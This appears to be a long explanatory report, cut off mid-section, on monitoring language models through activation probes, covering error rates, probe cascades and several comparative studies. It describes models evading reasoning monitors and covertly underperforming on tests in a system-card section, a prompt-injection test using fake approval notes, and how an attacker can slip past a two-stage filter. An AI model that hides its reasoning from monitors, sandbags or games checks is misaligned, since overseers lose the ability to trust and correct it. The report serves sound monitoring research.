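# Monitoring and correcting language models through their internal activations: methods, evidence and use in production

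## Reading and changing a model's internal state: the basics

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists step by step, and converts the result back into text. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. Developers can read activations while the model runs, for example to detect that a user wants help with a cyberattack. They can also alter activations to change what the model does. Both practices grew out of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

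Activations are attractive partly because the alternatives are unreliable or expensive. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, consider current training methods too fragile to rely on. A developer can also have a second language model check every exchange, but this may double the running cost if the second model is about as capable as the first. Activations add almost no cost because the model computes them anyway. As of late 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all describe small classifiers on activations as part of their working safeguards. Changing activations to correct a model at run time is far less documented in production. For both uses, the main uncertainty is how reliable they are outside the conditions in which they were tested.

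### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table then gives each token a starting list of numbers, called its embedding. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open-weight model from China, gives sizes typical of current systems: a vocabulary of 154,880 tokens, 6,144 numbers per token, and 78 main layers that process those numbers in order.

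Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, so that the numbers for "bank" can come to reflect a river mentioned ten words before. A feed-forward block then works on each token separately, and often supplies factual associations. Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that, leaving aside a rescaling step, the following holds for any token after any layer:

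activation = embedding + all attention outputs so far + all feed-forward outputs so far

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel between layers. What one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine each token's probability of coming next. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

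Below, an activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. GLM-5 produces 78 activations per token, or 479,232 numbers, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens yields about 479 million numbers. Monitors use a small fraction of these. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, read a single layer from the middle of the model. The token's position also matters because attention only reaches backwards, so only the last token has access to the entire input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. That makes the last token a natural place to look for properties of the whole prompt.

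*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model that carries several parallel vectors per token instead of the usual one. Each layer receives a weighted mix of these vectors and distributes its output back across them. The layer's input is still the ordinary size, but anyone building a monitor has to choose which of the parallel vectors to read.

### Why a concept can be a direction

A list of 6,144 numbers is also a point in a space with 6,144 dimensions. Most activation monitoring relies on the finding that moving in a particular direction through this space often corresponds to having more or less of a concept. In older word embeddings, for example, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". One activation can lie far along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example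 of an image of the Matterhorn, which scores high on "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak" together.

Individual artificial neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, although researchers had first hoped that each neuron would represent only one. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores many more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly perpendicular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that this remains a hypothesis for large models. If the hypothesis is right, a monitor that measures along one direction will also pick up a little of other concepts whose directions overlap with it.

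The claim that concepts are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it does not hold in its strong form. For example, language models appear to place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the claim can be tested only once it specifies the model, the place in the model, the exact concept and the data.

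Experiments with a small model trained on records of the board game Othello show how much the choice of concept matters. Researchers trained linear classifiers to identify the pieces on the board from the model's activations. Classifiers that labeled each piece as black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, while those that labeled it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% accuracy. The activations contained the information in both cases, but the black and white labels did not match how the model encoded it. A developer who looks for "harmful intent" faces the same risk, because the developer's definition may not match any direction in the model.

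Linear methods tend to work best in the middle layers of a network. In one 28-layer model that Lee and colleagues discuss, the fifteenth layer gave the best results for properties such as refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. Existing theory mostly predicts linear structure at the final layer, so nobody has a settled explanation for why the middle layers work better.

### The linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version for image-recognition networks and compared it to a thermometer: it takes a measurement without influencing the thing it measures. For a yes-or-no property the formula is

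p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a number called the bias. The term w·h is computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and it measures how far the activation lies along the direction w. The sigmoid converts the result into a score between 0 and 1.

The blog Astral Codex Ten imagines a model with just three neurons, whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) when the text is about cats. Suppose that a cat probe has the weights w = (2, −1, 4) and the bias b = −2, both invented for this illustration. Then

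w·h + b = (2 × 0.8) + (−1 × 0) + (4 × 0.35) − 2 = 1.6 + 0 + 1.4 − 2 = 1.0

and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. For a different activation, (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), the sum is −1.9 and p is about 0.13. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the first text and passes the second. With a threshold of 0.8 it flags neither.

To train the probe without changing the model, researchers run labeled examples through the model, store the activations, and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. A linear probe for a model the size of GLM-5 has 6,145 adjustable numbers, compared with 744 billion in the model. Some developers use slightly larger probes with a few layers of their own.

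A probe of this kind scores one token at a time, but a developer wants to judge a whole exchange. An activation monitor therefore needs a rule for combining scores as well as a threshold. The choice of rule can change the result. For example, if ten tokens in a 10,000-token document have a raw score of 5 and the rest have −2, the average is −1.99, which looks harmless, while the maximum is 5.

A probe's score is only as reliable as the examples used to train it. If the training texts about cats all concern pets, the probe may miss cats in a veterinary paper. For the same reason, a score of 0.73 cannot be read as a 73% probability once the incoming text differs from the training data. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but Lee and colleagues stress that probing cannot show whether the model uses that information to produce its output. To find out, researchers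 have to change the activation and see whether the output changes accordingly.

In steering, a developer alters a model's activations while it runs in order to change its behaviour. The simplest way is to add a chosen direction to them. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned features, and researchers then work out which concept, if any, each feature represents. Natural language autoencoders, a more recent and related method, turn an activation into a written description. Chain-of-thought monitoring checks the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts, and doesn't use activations.

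### Error rates, and why rare events are difficult

Two numbers describe how a monitor performs at a given threshold. The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

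Many papers instead report AUROC, the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1.0 is perfect separation. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but a poor guide to performance in use. Two monitors can both have an AUROC of 0.95 and perform very differently when the developer can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1%. Suppose monitor A scores 95% of harmful cases above every harmless case, and the other 5% below all of them. It detects 95% of harmful cases. Monitor B scores 5% of harmless cases above every harmful case, and the rest below all of them. It detects no harmful cases, because any threshold low enough to catch one would also flag that 5% of harmless cases.

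Even a good monitor runs into trouble when harm is rare. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, and that a monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Exchanges | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 1% | 9,999 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. Detecting every harmful exchange would add only five true alarms and would not reduce the number of false ones. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500 harmless exchanges. Developers therefore often use a probe as the first stage of a cascade and send only the suspicious cases on to a check that uses more compute. For the same reason, Kramár and colleagues give the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic when they set the threshold for their probes.

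On real traffic, unlike in the example, nobody knows which exchanges are harmful. Reviewers can examine the alarms and count how many were justified, but the harmful exchanges that raised no alarm are mixed in with nearly a million others. A developer can therefore estimate the false positive rate in production fairly well, but can usually estimate the detection rate only on test cases prepared in advance.

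### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse means that a user tries to use the model to cause harm, for example by asking for help breaking into a company's network. Misalignment means that the model itself departs from what its developers intend. For example, an agent (a model that acts over many steps with tools) might delete a failing software test when it was told to fix the program.

For misuse, developers can write or collect harmful requests and label them, though the labelling is sometimes hard. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their test case partly because harmful requests closely resemble legitimate ones from network defenders. Still, two experts can read the same request and compare their judgements.

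Misalignment is harder to label than misuse because clear examples are scarcer and researchers often have to provoke them artificially. Some kinds, such as deception, also depend on the model's internal processing, not just its output. Barez and colleagues note that when a probe flags deceptive reasoning, researchers still need to intervene on the model to find out whether it was a false alarm. Good results in detecting misuse are therefore weak evidence that a probe of the same form will detect misalignment.

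### Five stages of maturity

Monitoring and correction methods differ widely in how close they are to production use. The table lists five stages of development and what a result at each stage can and cannot show.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | Researchers test a method on cases they have prepared | How well the method separates known harmful and harmless cases | Performance on real traffic |
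| Use in audits | Investigators apply the method to a particular model, often before release | Whether it helps to find or explain a problem | How many problems it missed |
| Shadow deployment | The safeguard runs on real traffic, and the developer records its verdicts without acting on them | How often it raises an alarm, and what it costs to run | How users adapt once it has consequences |
| Live flagging | Alarms go to a human reviewer or a further check | What share of alarms survives review | Harmful cases that raised no alarm |
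| Live blocking or correction | The system stops or changes an output automatically | Effects on users, including wrongly blocked requests | Harmful cases that raised no alarm |

When a method reaches a later stage, it shows that a developer was willing to depend on it and found its cost and false alarms tolerable. The evidence of its accuracy may be no better, because laboratory cases are labeled and most live traffic is not. For example, Google DeepMind runs probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses, but the detection rates that Kramár and colleagues report for them come from prepared sets of attacks.

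## Arguments over what internal monitoring can deliver

Developers already rely on probes, but researchers disagree about how much protection to expect from them. Cost and speed are less controversial. The harder questions are whether activations reveal anything that the text of an exchange does not, and how reliable a safeguard must be before anyone should depend on it.

### Cost and timing

A linear probe on a model the size of GLM-5 needs about 6,000 multiplications per token, while a second large language model used as a monitor needs billions. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, adds that a probe can raise an alarm before a harmful action is complete and can use features that a small text classifier might need far more data or compute to recover.

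Timing matters most for agents, which can take actions such as deleting a database. A monitor that sends each finished command to a second model must either delay every step or let commands run before they are checked. A probe can produce a score as soon as the main model has read the latest input, before it writes the command. This score is only a forecast because token selection is usually partly random, so the same input can lead to a harmless command in one run and a harmful one in the next.

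### The decline of readable reasoning

Another argument for probes is that chain-of-thought monitoring, the main alternative, may be getting worse. It has worked well so far, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes it as potentially far more effective than checking actions and outputs alone. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever among others, warns that this advantage might be fragile.

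In September 2026 OpenAI reported such a decline. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable widely released model, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one group of tests, a second model had to answer questions about what each model had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. When the second model saw only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none, and often left out the evidence. In two test environments the gap persisted even when the reasoning was long. There, a change the researchers introduced shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

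Astra also has much more control over its reasoning text. Researchers asked the models to reason under odd constraints, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model with this ability could keep incriminating content out of its reasoning.

Two further tests suggest that Astra can do so. In the first, researchers instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack when the prompt did not mention monitoring, but substantially fewer when the prompt said that such a monitor was present. Some successful attacks then contained no written reasoning. In the second test, researchers told the models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge without getting caught. The monitor recognised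 fewer than 11% of the questions on which Astra underperformed, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch such covert underperformance.

These results come mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to misbehave. A monitor that had access to actions as well as reasoning caught every attack on the decoy. Astra also failed to hide long calculations from a monitor with the full record, which detected every secret maths problem that took between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. OpenAI therefore thinks the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little written reasoning.

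The range of such tasks seems to be growing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated how difficult a maths problem Astra and Sol could each solve half the time without writing any reasoning. Measured in minutes, the difficulty was 30.9 for Astra and 3.6 for Sol. The institute cautioned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data. It did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

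OpenAI links the greater control over reasoning to this growing ability to work without it, and is quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible. Outside researchers have worried about one such change, recurrent depth, in which a model passes its activations through the same layers more than once, so that more of the work happens between one written token and the next. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes the dispute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the coverage had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited its use of the technique.

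OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating, although its *Path to Astra* shows that it already uses activation classifiers against cyber abuse. As models' reasoning becomes less readable, a second signal becomes more valuable, but that doesn't mean probes can provide one. Computation that a model doesn't write out still has to pass through its activations, but a probe will detect it only if developers have suitable training examples and the information is in a form the probe can read.

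### The information ceiling

The main theoretical objection is that activations contain no information beyond what went into them. Let O stand for everything available to an observer who has the model and the complete text that it processed, including hidden instructions and the results of tool calls. The activation A is the result of running the model on that text, so it is a function of O:

A = f(O)

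Suppose a monitor applies a rule h to the activations A. An observer with O can run the model to obtain A = f(O) and apply the same rule, so every monitor that reads activations has an equivalent that starts from O. The reverse does not hold, because two different texts can produce the same activation at a given place in the model. The best possible rule based on O is therefore at least as good as the best possible rule based on A.

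Gao expresses this in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If Y is the property of interest, such as whether the agent will carry out a harmful instruction, then

I(Y; A | O) = 0

Once the observer has O, the activation reveals nothing more about Y. Randomness in the model's output does not change this for tokens already written, because they are part of the text. The result depends on O being complete. A reviewer who sees the conversation but not the hidden system prompt can learn something from the activations, because the system prompt affected them.

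Real monitors, unlike this ideal observer, have limited compute and data, and using activations can save both. The number 3,599 determines its prime factors, but someone who is given 59 and 61 doesn't have to work them out. Similarly, a large model may already have computed that a piece of code exploits a security flaw. A small probe can use that result, while a text classifier has to learn to recognise such flaws from its own training examples.

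This advantage shrinks when the alternative is another capable language model, which has its own useful internal features. Gao therefore requires a probe to beat a competitive monitor that uses the observable information available at the same moment before concluding that activations improve prediction. A good probe score alone is not enough. Even beating that monitor does not show that the activations hold privileged information or reveal a hidden intention.

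### How much the original run adds

Earlier comparisons have given mixed results. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, cite both work in which models explained their own activations better than other models could and recent studies in which activations gave no consistent improvement over text alone. Their own experiment, from October 2026, is narrower and tests whether a monitor does better when it reads the activations from the run that produced a behaviour than when the same model processes the same exchange again in a slightly different form.

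The main task concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The models read anecdotes from an online forum and judged whether the writer was in the wrong. Each model answered once without a hint and once with a hint that favoured one of the two answers. The researchers kept only cases in which the model gave the favoured answer after seeing the hint. They labelled a case positive if the model had answered differently without the hint, and negative if it had given the same answer. The monitor saw only the run with the hint, so it had to infer what the model would have said without it. The researchers switched off written reasoning throughout.

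Their monitor was more flexible than a linear probe. It was a small set of extra weights, known as a LoRA adapter, which became active only after the exchange had ended. The model then received the question "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" and answered yes or no, with access to stored results from every layer and token of the exchange. The researchers trained one such monitor on the original run and others on three altered versions:

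- In the paraphrased version, another model had reworded the anecdote.
- In the serialized version, the wording was unchanged, but the whole exchange appeared inside a single user message.
- In the system-prompted version, the exchange was unchanged, but an added instruction described it as a replay of an earlier conversation.

All the monitors had to predict behaviour in the original run. The researchers also tested two simpler methods, which were to ask the untrained model the same yes-or-no question and to measure how strongly the model had favoured the hinted answer (the logit margin), on the theory that a weak preference suggests the hint made the difference. The table gives the average AUROC over five training runs.

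| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Serialized | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Logit margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Untrained model's own answer | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The original run gave the best results for every model, but its lead was small when the altered version kept the exact wording. The largest gain over the strongest altered version was 0.014, for Qwen3-32B (95% confidence interval 0.009 to 0.019), or about 1.4 more correctly ranked pairs of cases in every 100. For Gemma-4-12B the gain was 0.004, and the interval included zero.

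A second task tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents accepted or rejected proposed code changes, some of which came with a false note that a human reviewer had approved them. For Qwen3-14B, the original run gave an AUROC of 0.94 and the best altered version gave 0.93. For Gemma-4-12B, the figures were 0.80 and 0.79, and the logit margin alone reached 0.82, although that difference was within the margin of error. Oldfield and colleagues left out the two larger models because they accepted or rejected nearly every change.

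The researchers also tested whether their monitors could read activations at all. They added a random direction to Qwen3-14B's activations, with either a positive or a negative sign, while the text gave no clue to the sign. The monitors learned to identify the sign, so the small gap in the main results does not come from an inability to read internal states. The gap suggests that most of what the monitors used was also available when the model reread the same text, as one would expect from the information ceiling.

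The original run helped more in difficult cases where rewording the anecdote changed the model's answer without a hint. Each model's test data included between 126 and 172 of these cases. Every method did worse on them, and the AUROC of the logit margin was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. The monitor trained on the original run was still the best for all four models, often by a comparatively large amount. For Qwen3-14B, it also did better at predicting, before the model received a hint, whether the hint would change its answer, so the monitor's advantage did not depend on detecting the hint's effect.

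All of the altered versions used the same model's activations, so the experiment did not compare activations with a separate model that reads text. It also used only models with at most 32 billion parameters and questions with two possible answers. When the researchers set a threshold, the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are genuine, rose by up to 0.04 in the sycophancy task and by almost nothing in the agent task. Reading activations during the original run takes little computation, which may matter more to a developer than the extra accuracy, except perhaps in cases that depend on fine details of wording.

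### Correlates and causes

A probe learns whatever separates its labeled examples, whether or not that is the property the developer meant it to detect. Suppose 95% of the attack requests in a training set contain exploit code, but only 5% of the harmless requests do. A probe that detects only exploit code will catch 95% of attack requests and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones on similar test data. If a security company then starts using the model, and 90% of its harmless requests contain exploit code, the probe will wrongly flag 90% of its harmless requests.

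Oldfield and colleagues describe a real case that may be similar. Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes still performed well when the model was given only a description of the nouns and entities in each question. Much of the signal may therefore come from the topic rather than the model's confidence in its own knowledge, since models answer questions on some subjects more accurately than on others.

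A probe can accurately detect a concept without identifying what causes the behaviour, so changing the activations it reads may not change the behaviour. For example, an activation direction that accompanies deception might help produce the deception, result from it, or share a cause with it, such as something else in the prompt. The probe would have a good AUROC in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires intervening on the activation.

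Monitoring can rely on a signal that only correlates with a behaviour, as long as the correlation holds, but steering needs a direction that influences the behaviour. Even a good predictor can worsen results when a system acts on its predictions. Gao cites a critic model with an AUROC of 0.94 that could reduce an agent's success rate when it triggered interventions. Training can also break a correlation. Astral Codex Ten points out that if developers penalise a model during training whenever a probe detects a concept, the model can come to represent that concept in a different direction. The probe then no longer detects the concept, although the model still uses it.

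### How much reliability to expect

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for optimism in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that models could develop an unintended capacity for deception because developers train them rather than design their behaviour line by line, and that the same process makes this capacity hard to detect from the outside. He saw a realistic prospect of an "MRI for AI" that would reveal such problems, but worried that capabilities were advancing faster than the research. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* quotes him as saying Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That goal is hard to check because a developer rarely knows how many problems a method has missed.

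Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied soon afterwards in a personal capacity. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), he does not expect current research approaches to produce highly reliable ways of monitoring superintelligent systems. He doubts interpretability in particular because its methods produce errors, researchers have no ground truth to check their readings against, and it is hard to prove that deception is absent. If a probe does not detect deception, the model may be honest, or it may represent deception in a way that the probe does not capture.

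Nanda is no more confident in methods that look only at inputs and outputs, because a sufficiently intelligent system could get around them. He recommends combining several imperfect methods, including interpretability. After publication, he acknowledged that Amodei's essay does not explicitly make the claim he had set out to refute, that interpretability is the only reliable path to detecting deception. The two positions are therefore closer than the essays' titles suggest. Amodei set a near-term goal of detecting most problems, while Nanda doubts that interpretability can be highly reliable for systems more capable than today's.

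A reader commenting on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues that internal evidence may fail to convince others even when it correctly identifies a deceptive model. To justify withdrawing a profitable product, a company would probably need examples of bad behaviour as well as a probe score.

Nanda later spoke more favourably of probes than of the field's original ambitions. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes" and described them as simple, boring and effective. The interviewer, Wiblin, summarised Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious form of interpretability is "probably dead". Nanda no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model is not deceptive, but he doesn't expect anything else to do so either, and he opposes large cuts to interpretability research.

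In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards work that researchers can validate on current ones. One of his examples was Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. Others in the field had similar reasons for caution. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapping the concepts inside the same model got different results, and that attempts to use such maps for lie detection generally failed to beat simpler techniques.

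This approach suits probes, which developers can use without fully understanding how the model works. But it does not solve the problem of correlates, because a method can do well on a test task by detecting something that only correlates with the intended target.

The value of Nanda's portfolio depends on whether its layers miss different cases. If a text monitor misses 10% of harmful cases and a probe misses 20%, only 2% escape both when their errors are independent. But if the probe misses every case that the text monitor misses, 10% still escape and the probe adds nothing to detection. The results of Oldfield and colleagues give some reason to expect overlap, since their monitors recovered most of their accuracy from a second reading of the same text. To measure the overlap, a developer would have to run both monitors on the same labeled cases and count the harmful ones that neither detects.

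## Laboratory tests of probes on single exchanges

Several research groups have tested probes and text classifiers on the same labeled cases, usually single prompts or short conversations. The results depend heavily on the training examples and on how much effort the researchers put into the text classifiers. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) documents the process of building a probe, from writing the training examples to choosing a threshold.

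### From examples to an alarm

McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They had no collection of such conversations, so they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write one. At first GPT-4o signalled high or low stakes with particular words, which a probe could have learned instead of the concept. So the researchers had GPT-4o first invent pairs of situations on the same topic and with the same kinds of people. In one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is polluting the sea in the first situation, and a class loses interest in its composting project in the second. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping length, tone and language similar within the pair. Finally, it rated the stakes of every message from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped messages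 with middling or uncertain ratings and those that relied on particular words to signal the stakes, which left about 8,000.

This did not remove the problem entirely. A classifier that only counted words reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, using words such as "crisis" as signs of high stakes and "whiskers" as signs of low stakes. But on conversations from other sources, a word-based classifier did much worse than the probe, so the probe had learned more than vocabulary.

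To choose a layer, McKenzie and colleagues trained probes at different layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers, and compared them by cross-validation. They trained on four fifths of the data, tested on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until each fifth had served as the test set. Accuracy rose until layer 30 and then slowly declined. They used layer 31.

The researchers also compared six pooling rules, or ways of combining individual token scores. The table applies them to the earlier example of a 10,000-token document in which ten tokens have a raw score of 5 and the rest have −2. Here, the ten tokens are assumed to be consecutive and in the middle of the document.

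| Pooling rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all scores | −1.99 |
| Last token | Score of the final token | −2 |
| Maximum | Highest score | 5 |
| Maximum of rolling means | Highest average over any 40 tokens in a row | −0.25 |
| Softmax | Average in which each token has the weight e^(score/5) | −1.97 |
| Attention | Average with learned weights | Depends on the weights |

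An attention probe learns two directions. One, v, scores each token, and the other, q, determines how much that token counts:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v·hₜ), where aₜ = e^(q·hₜ) / Σₛ e^(q·hₛ)

If q·h is 0 for every token, the result is the ordinary mean. If q·h is 8 for the ten suspicious tokens and 0 for the others, those ten dominate the result, which is 3.24. Attention can also mislead a probe. In one of the researchers' examples, the word "jammer" received a high-stakes score, but "research" and "purposes" received most of the weight, so the probe classified the text as low-stakes.

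Attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best on the test conversations, with only small differences between them, while using only the last token consistently worked poorly. McKenzie and colleagues think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. But their texts had at most 4,000 tokens, and averaging becomes riskier as texts get longer. Taking the maximum avoids that problem, but then a single misjudged token can flag an entire document. Google's later probe designs for very long inputs address the same trade-off.

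Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty for wrong predictions. For an example with label y (1 for high stakes, 0 for low) and predicted score p, the usual penalty is

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

A score of 0.73 gives a loss of 0.31 if the label is 1 and 1.31 if it is 0. Researchers often add a penalty for large weights, since a probe with thousands of weights can otherwise fit accidental patterns in a small dataset.

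The last step is to choose a threshold. For a false positive rate of 1%, the developer picks the score that only 1% of harmless examples exceed, then counts how many harmful examples score above it. There is no special reason to use 0.5, because a probe's scores can be too low overall. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues, for example, consistently rated conversations as less serious than GPT-4o did.

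### Probes against text classifiers

McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on six datasets that differed from the training data, including medical reports, social media posts about mental health, and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. The attention probe reached an average AUROC of 0.916. The researchers compared it with language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters used as text classifiers, some given instructions and others fine-tuned on the probe's training data. The probe performed about as well as models with 8 to 12 billion parameters while using roughly a millionth of the computation. Llama-3.3-70B, when prompted to classify the conversations, did better than the probe that used its activations, although the paper gives two different figures for Llama's average AUROC, 0.929 and 0.970.

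The probe looked weaker at a low false positive rate. When 1% of low-stakes conversations raised an alarm, it detected 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best text classifier. A prompted model with 8 billion parameters had a lower AUROC than the probe but a higher detection rate at this false positive rate. A developer who compared the two by AUROC would have chosen the probe, which was the worse choice for a system that acts directly on alarms.

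McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend probes as a first filter, where a false positive rate of 20–40% might be acceptable because an alarm only triggers another check. At those rates, the second classifier would have to process 20–40% of harmless traffic, so the filter could cut that classifier's running cost by at most 60–80%.

In the paper's own cascade, the probe scored every conversation and sent those closest to its median score, where it was presumably least certain, to a text classifier. The system then averaged the two scores for those conversations. Sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model gave the same AUROC as sending all of them. Most combinations did better than the probe alone, even some in which the text classifier was weaker than the probe. This suggests that the two made partly different errors, as a layered defence requires. However, combining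 the probe with one very small prompted model made the results much worse.

Hand-written tests revealed some of the probe's errors. It rated a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". It could also misclassify praise for "responsible money laundering" and a request for help with harassing people that followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary. Adding just 32 labeled conversations from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably, and with more of them it outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers did not give the fine-tuned text classifiers the same extra examples.

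In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic ran a related comparison for a narrower danger, prompts that seek instructions for biological weapons. They trained classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmless. Many of the harmful prompts were disguised with methods such as ciphers or known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. The test set included about 4,000 disguised dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts that hired attackers had used to get a harmful response from a Claude model.

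To focus on low false positive rates, the researchers measured the area under the detection curve with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale, from 0.1% to 10%. The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. They compared three probes:

- The mean probe averages the activations over the whole prompt.
- The suffix probe adds a question about whether the prompt is harmful and reads the activation at the end of that question.
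- The moving-average probe scores each token separately and keeps a running average that favours recent tokens. Its final score is the highest value that this average reaches.

The formula for the running average is

averageₜ = 0.5 × scoreₜ + 0.5 × averageₜ₋₁

In the 10,000-token example, ordinary tokens score 0.12 after the sigmoid and suspicious ones score 0.99. One suspicious token raises the running average to 0.56, and ten in a row raise it to 0.99, while the mean over the whole document stays at 0.12. The rule therefore responds to a short harmful passage without giving a single odd token full weight.

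The moving-average and suffix probes performed about as well as, or slightly better than, a separate text classifier 2% of the size of the main model, but worse than one that used 9% as much computation as the main model. The mean probe did worse than the smallest text classifier, which had an overhead of 0.6%. The researchers also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier. It added only one layer's worth of computation, but performed about as well as a classifier that used 25% as much computation as the main model, and almost as well as a full-sized one.

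Cunningham and colleagues also used the probes as a first stage before the full-sized classifier. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the cost of such a system is approximately

total cost = cost of first stage + share of harmless prompts passed on × cost of second stage

If the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the large second-stage model and passes 5% of harmless prompts on to it, the two stages together use 5.1% of the compute needed to classify every harmless prompt with the large model. In the experiment, the best first stages cut compute more than tenfold with no significant loss of accuracy.

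This accuracy was measured on a fixed set of attacks. The red-teamers had attacked a different generation of Claude models and did not know about the probes. An attacker who knows about a two-stage system only needs to get past the probe, because prompts that the probe passes as harmless never reach the larger classifier. The comparison may also have been somewhat unfair to the small text classifiers, which could have improved with more training data. Anthropic later built a production filter, Constitutional Classifiers++, that also uses probes.

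### Spending more computation on difficult inputs

A linear probe does the same small calculation for every prompt. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, developed one that can continue calculating when a case is unclear. Their truncated polynomial classifier starts with an ordinary linear probe on the average activation z and adds further terms:

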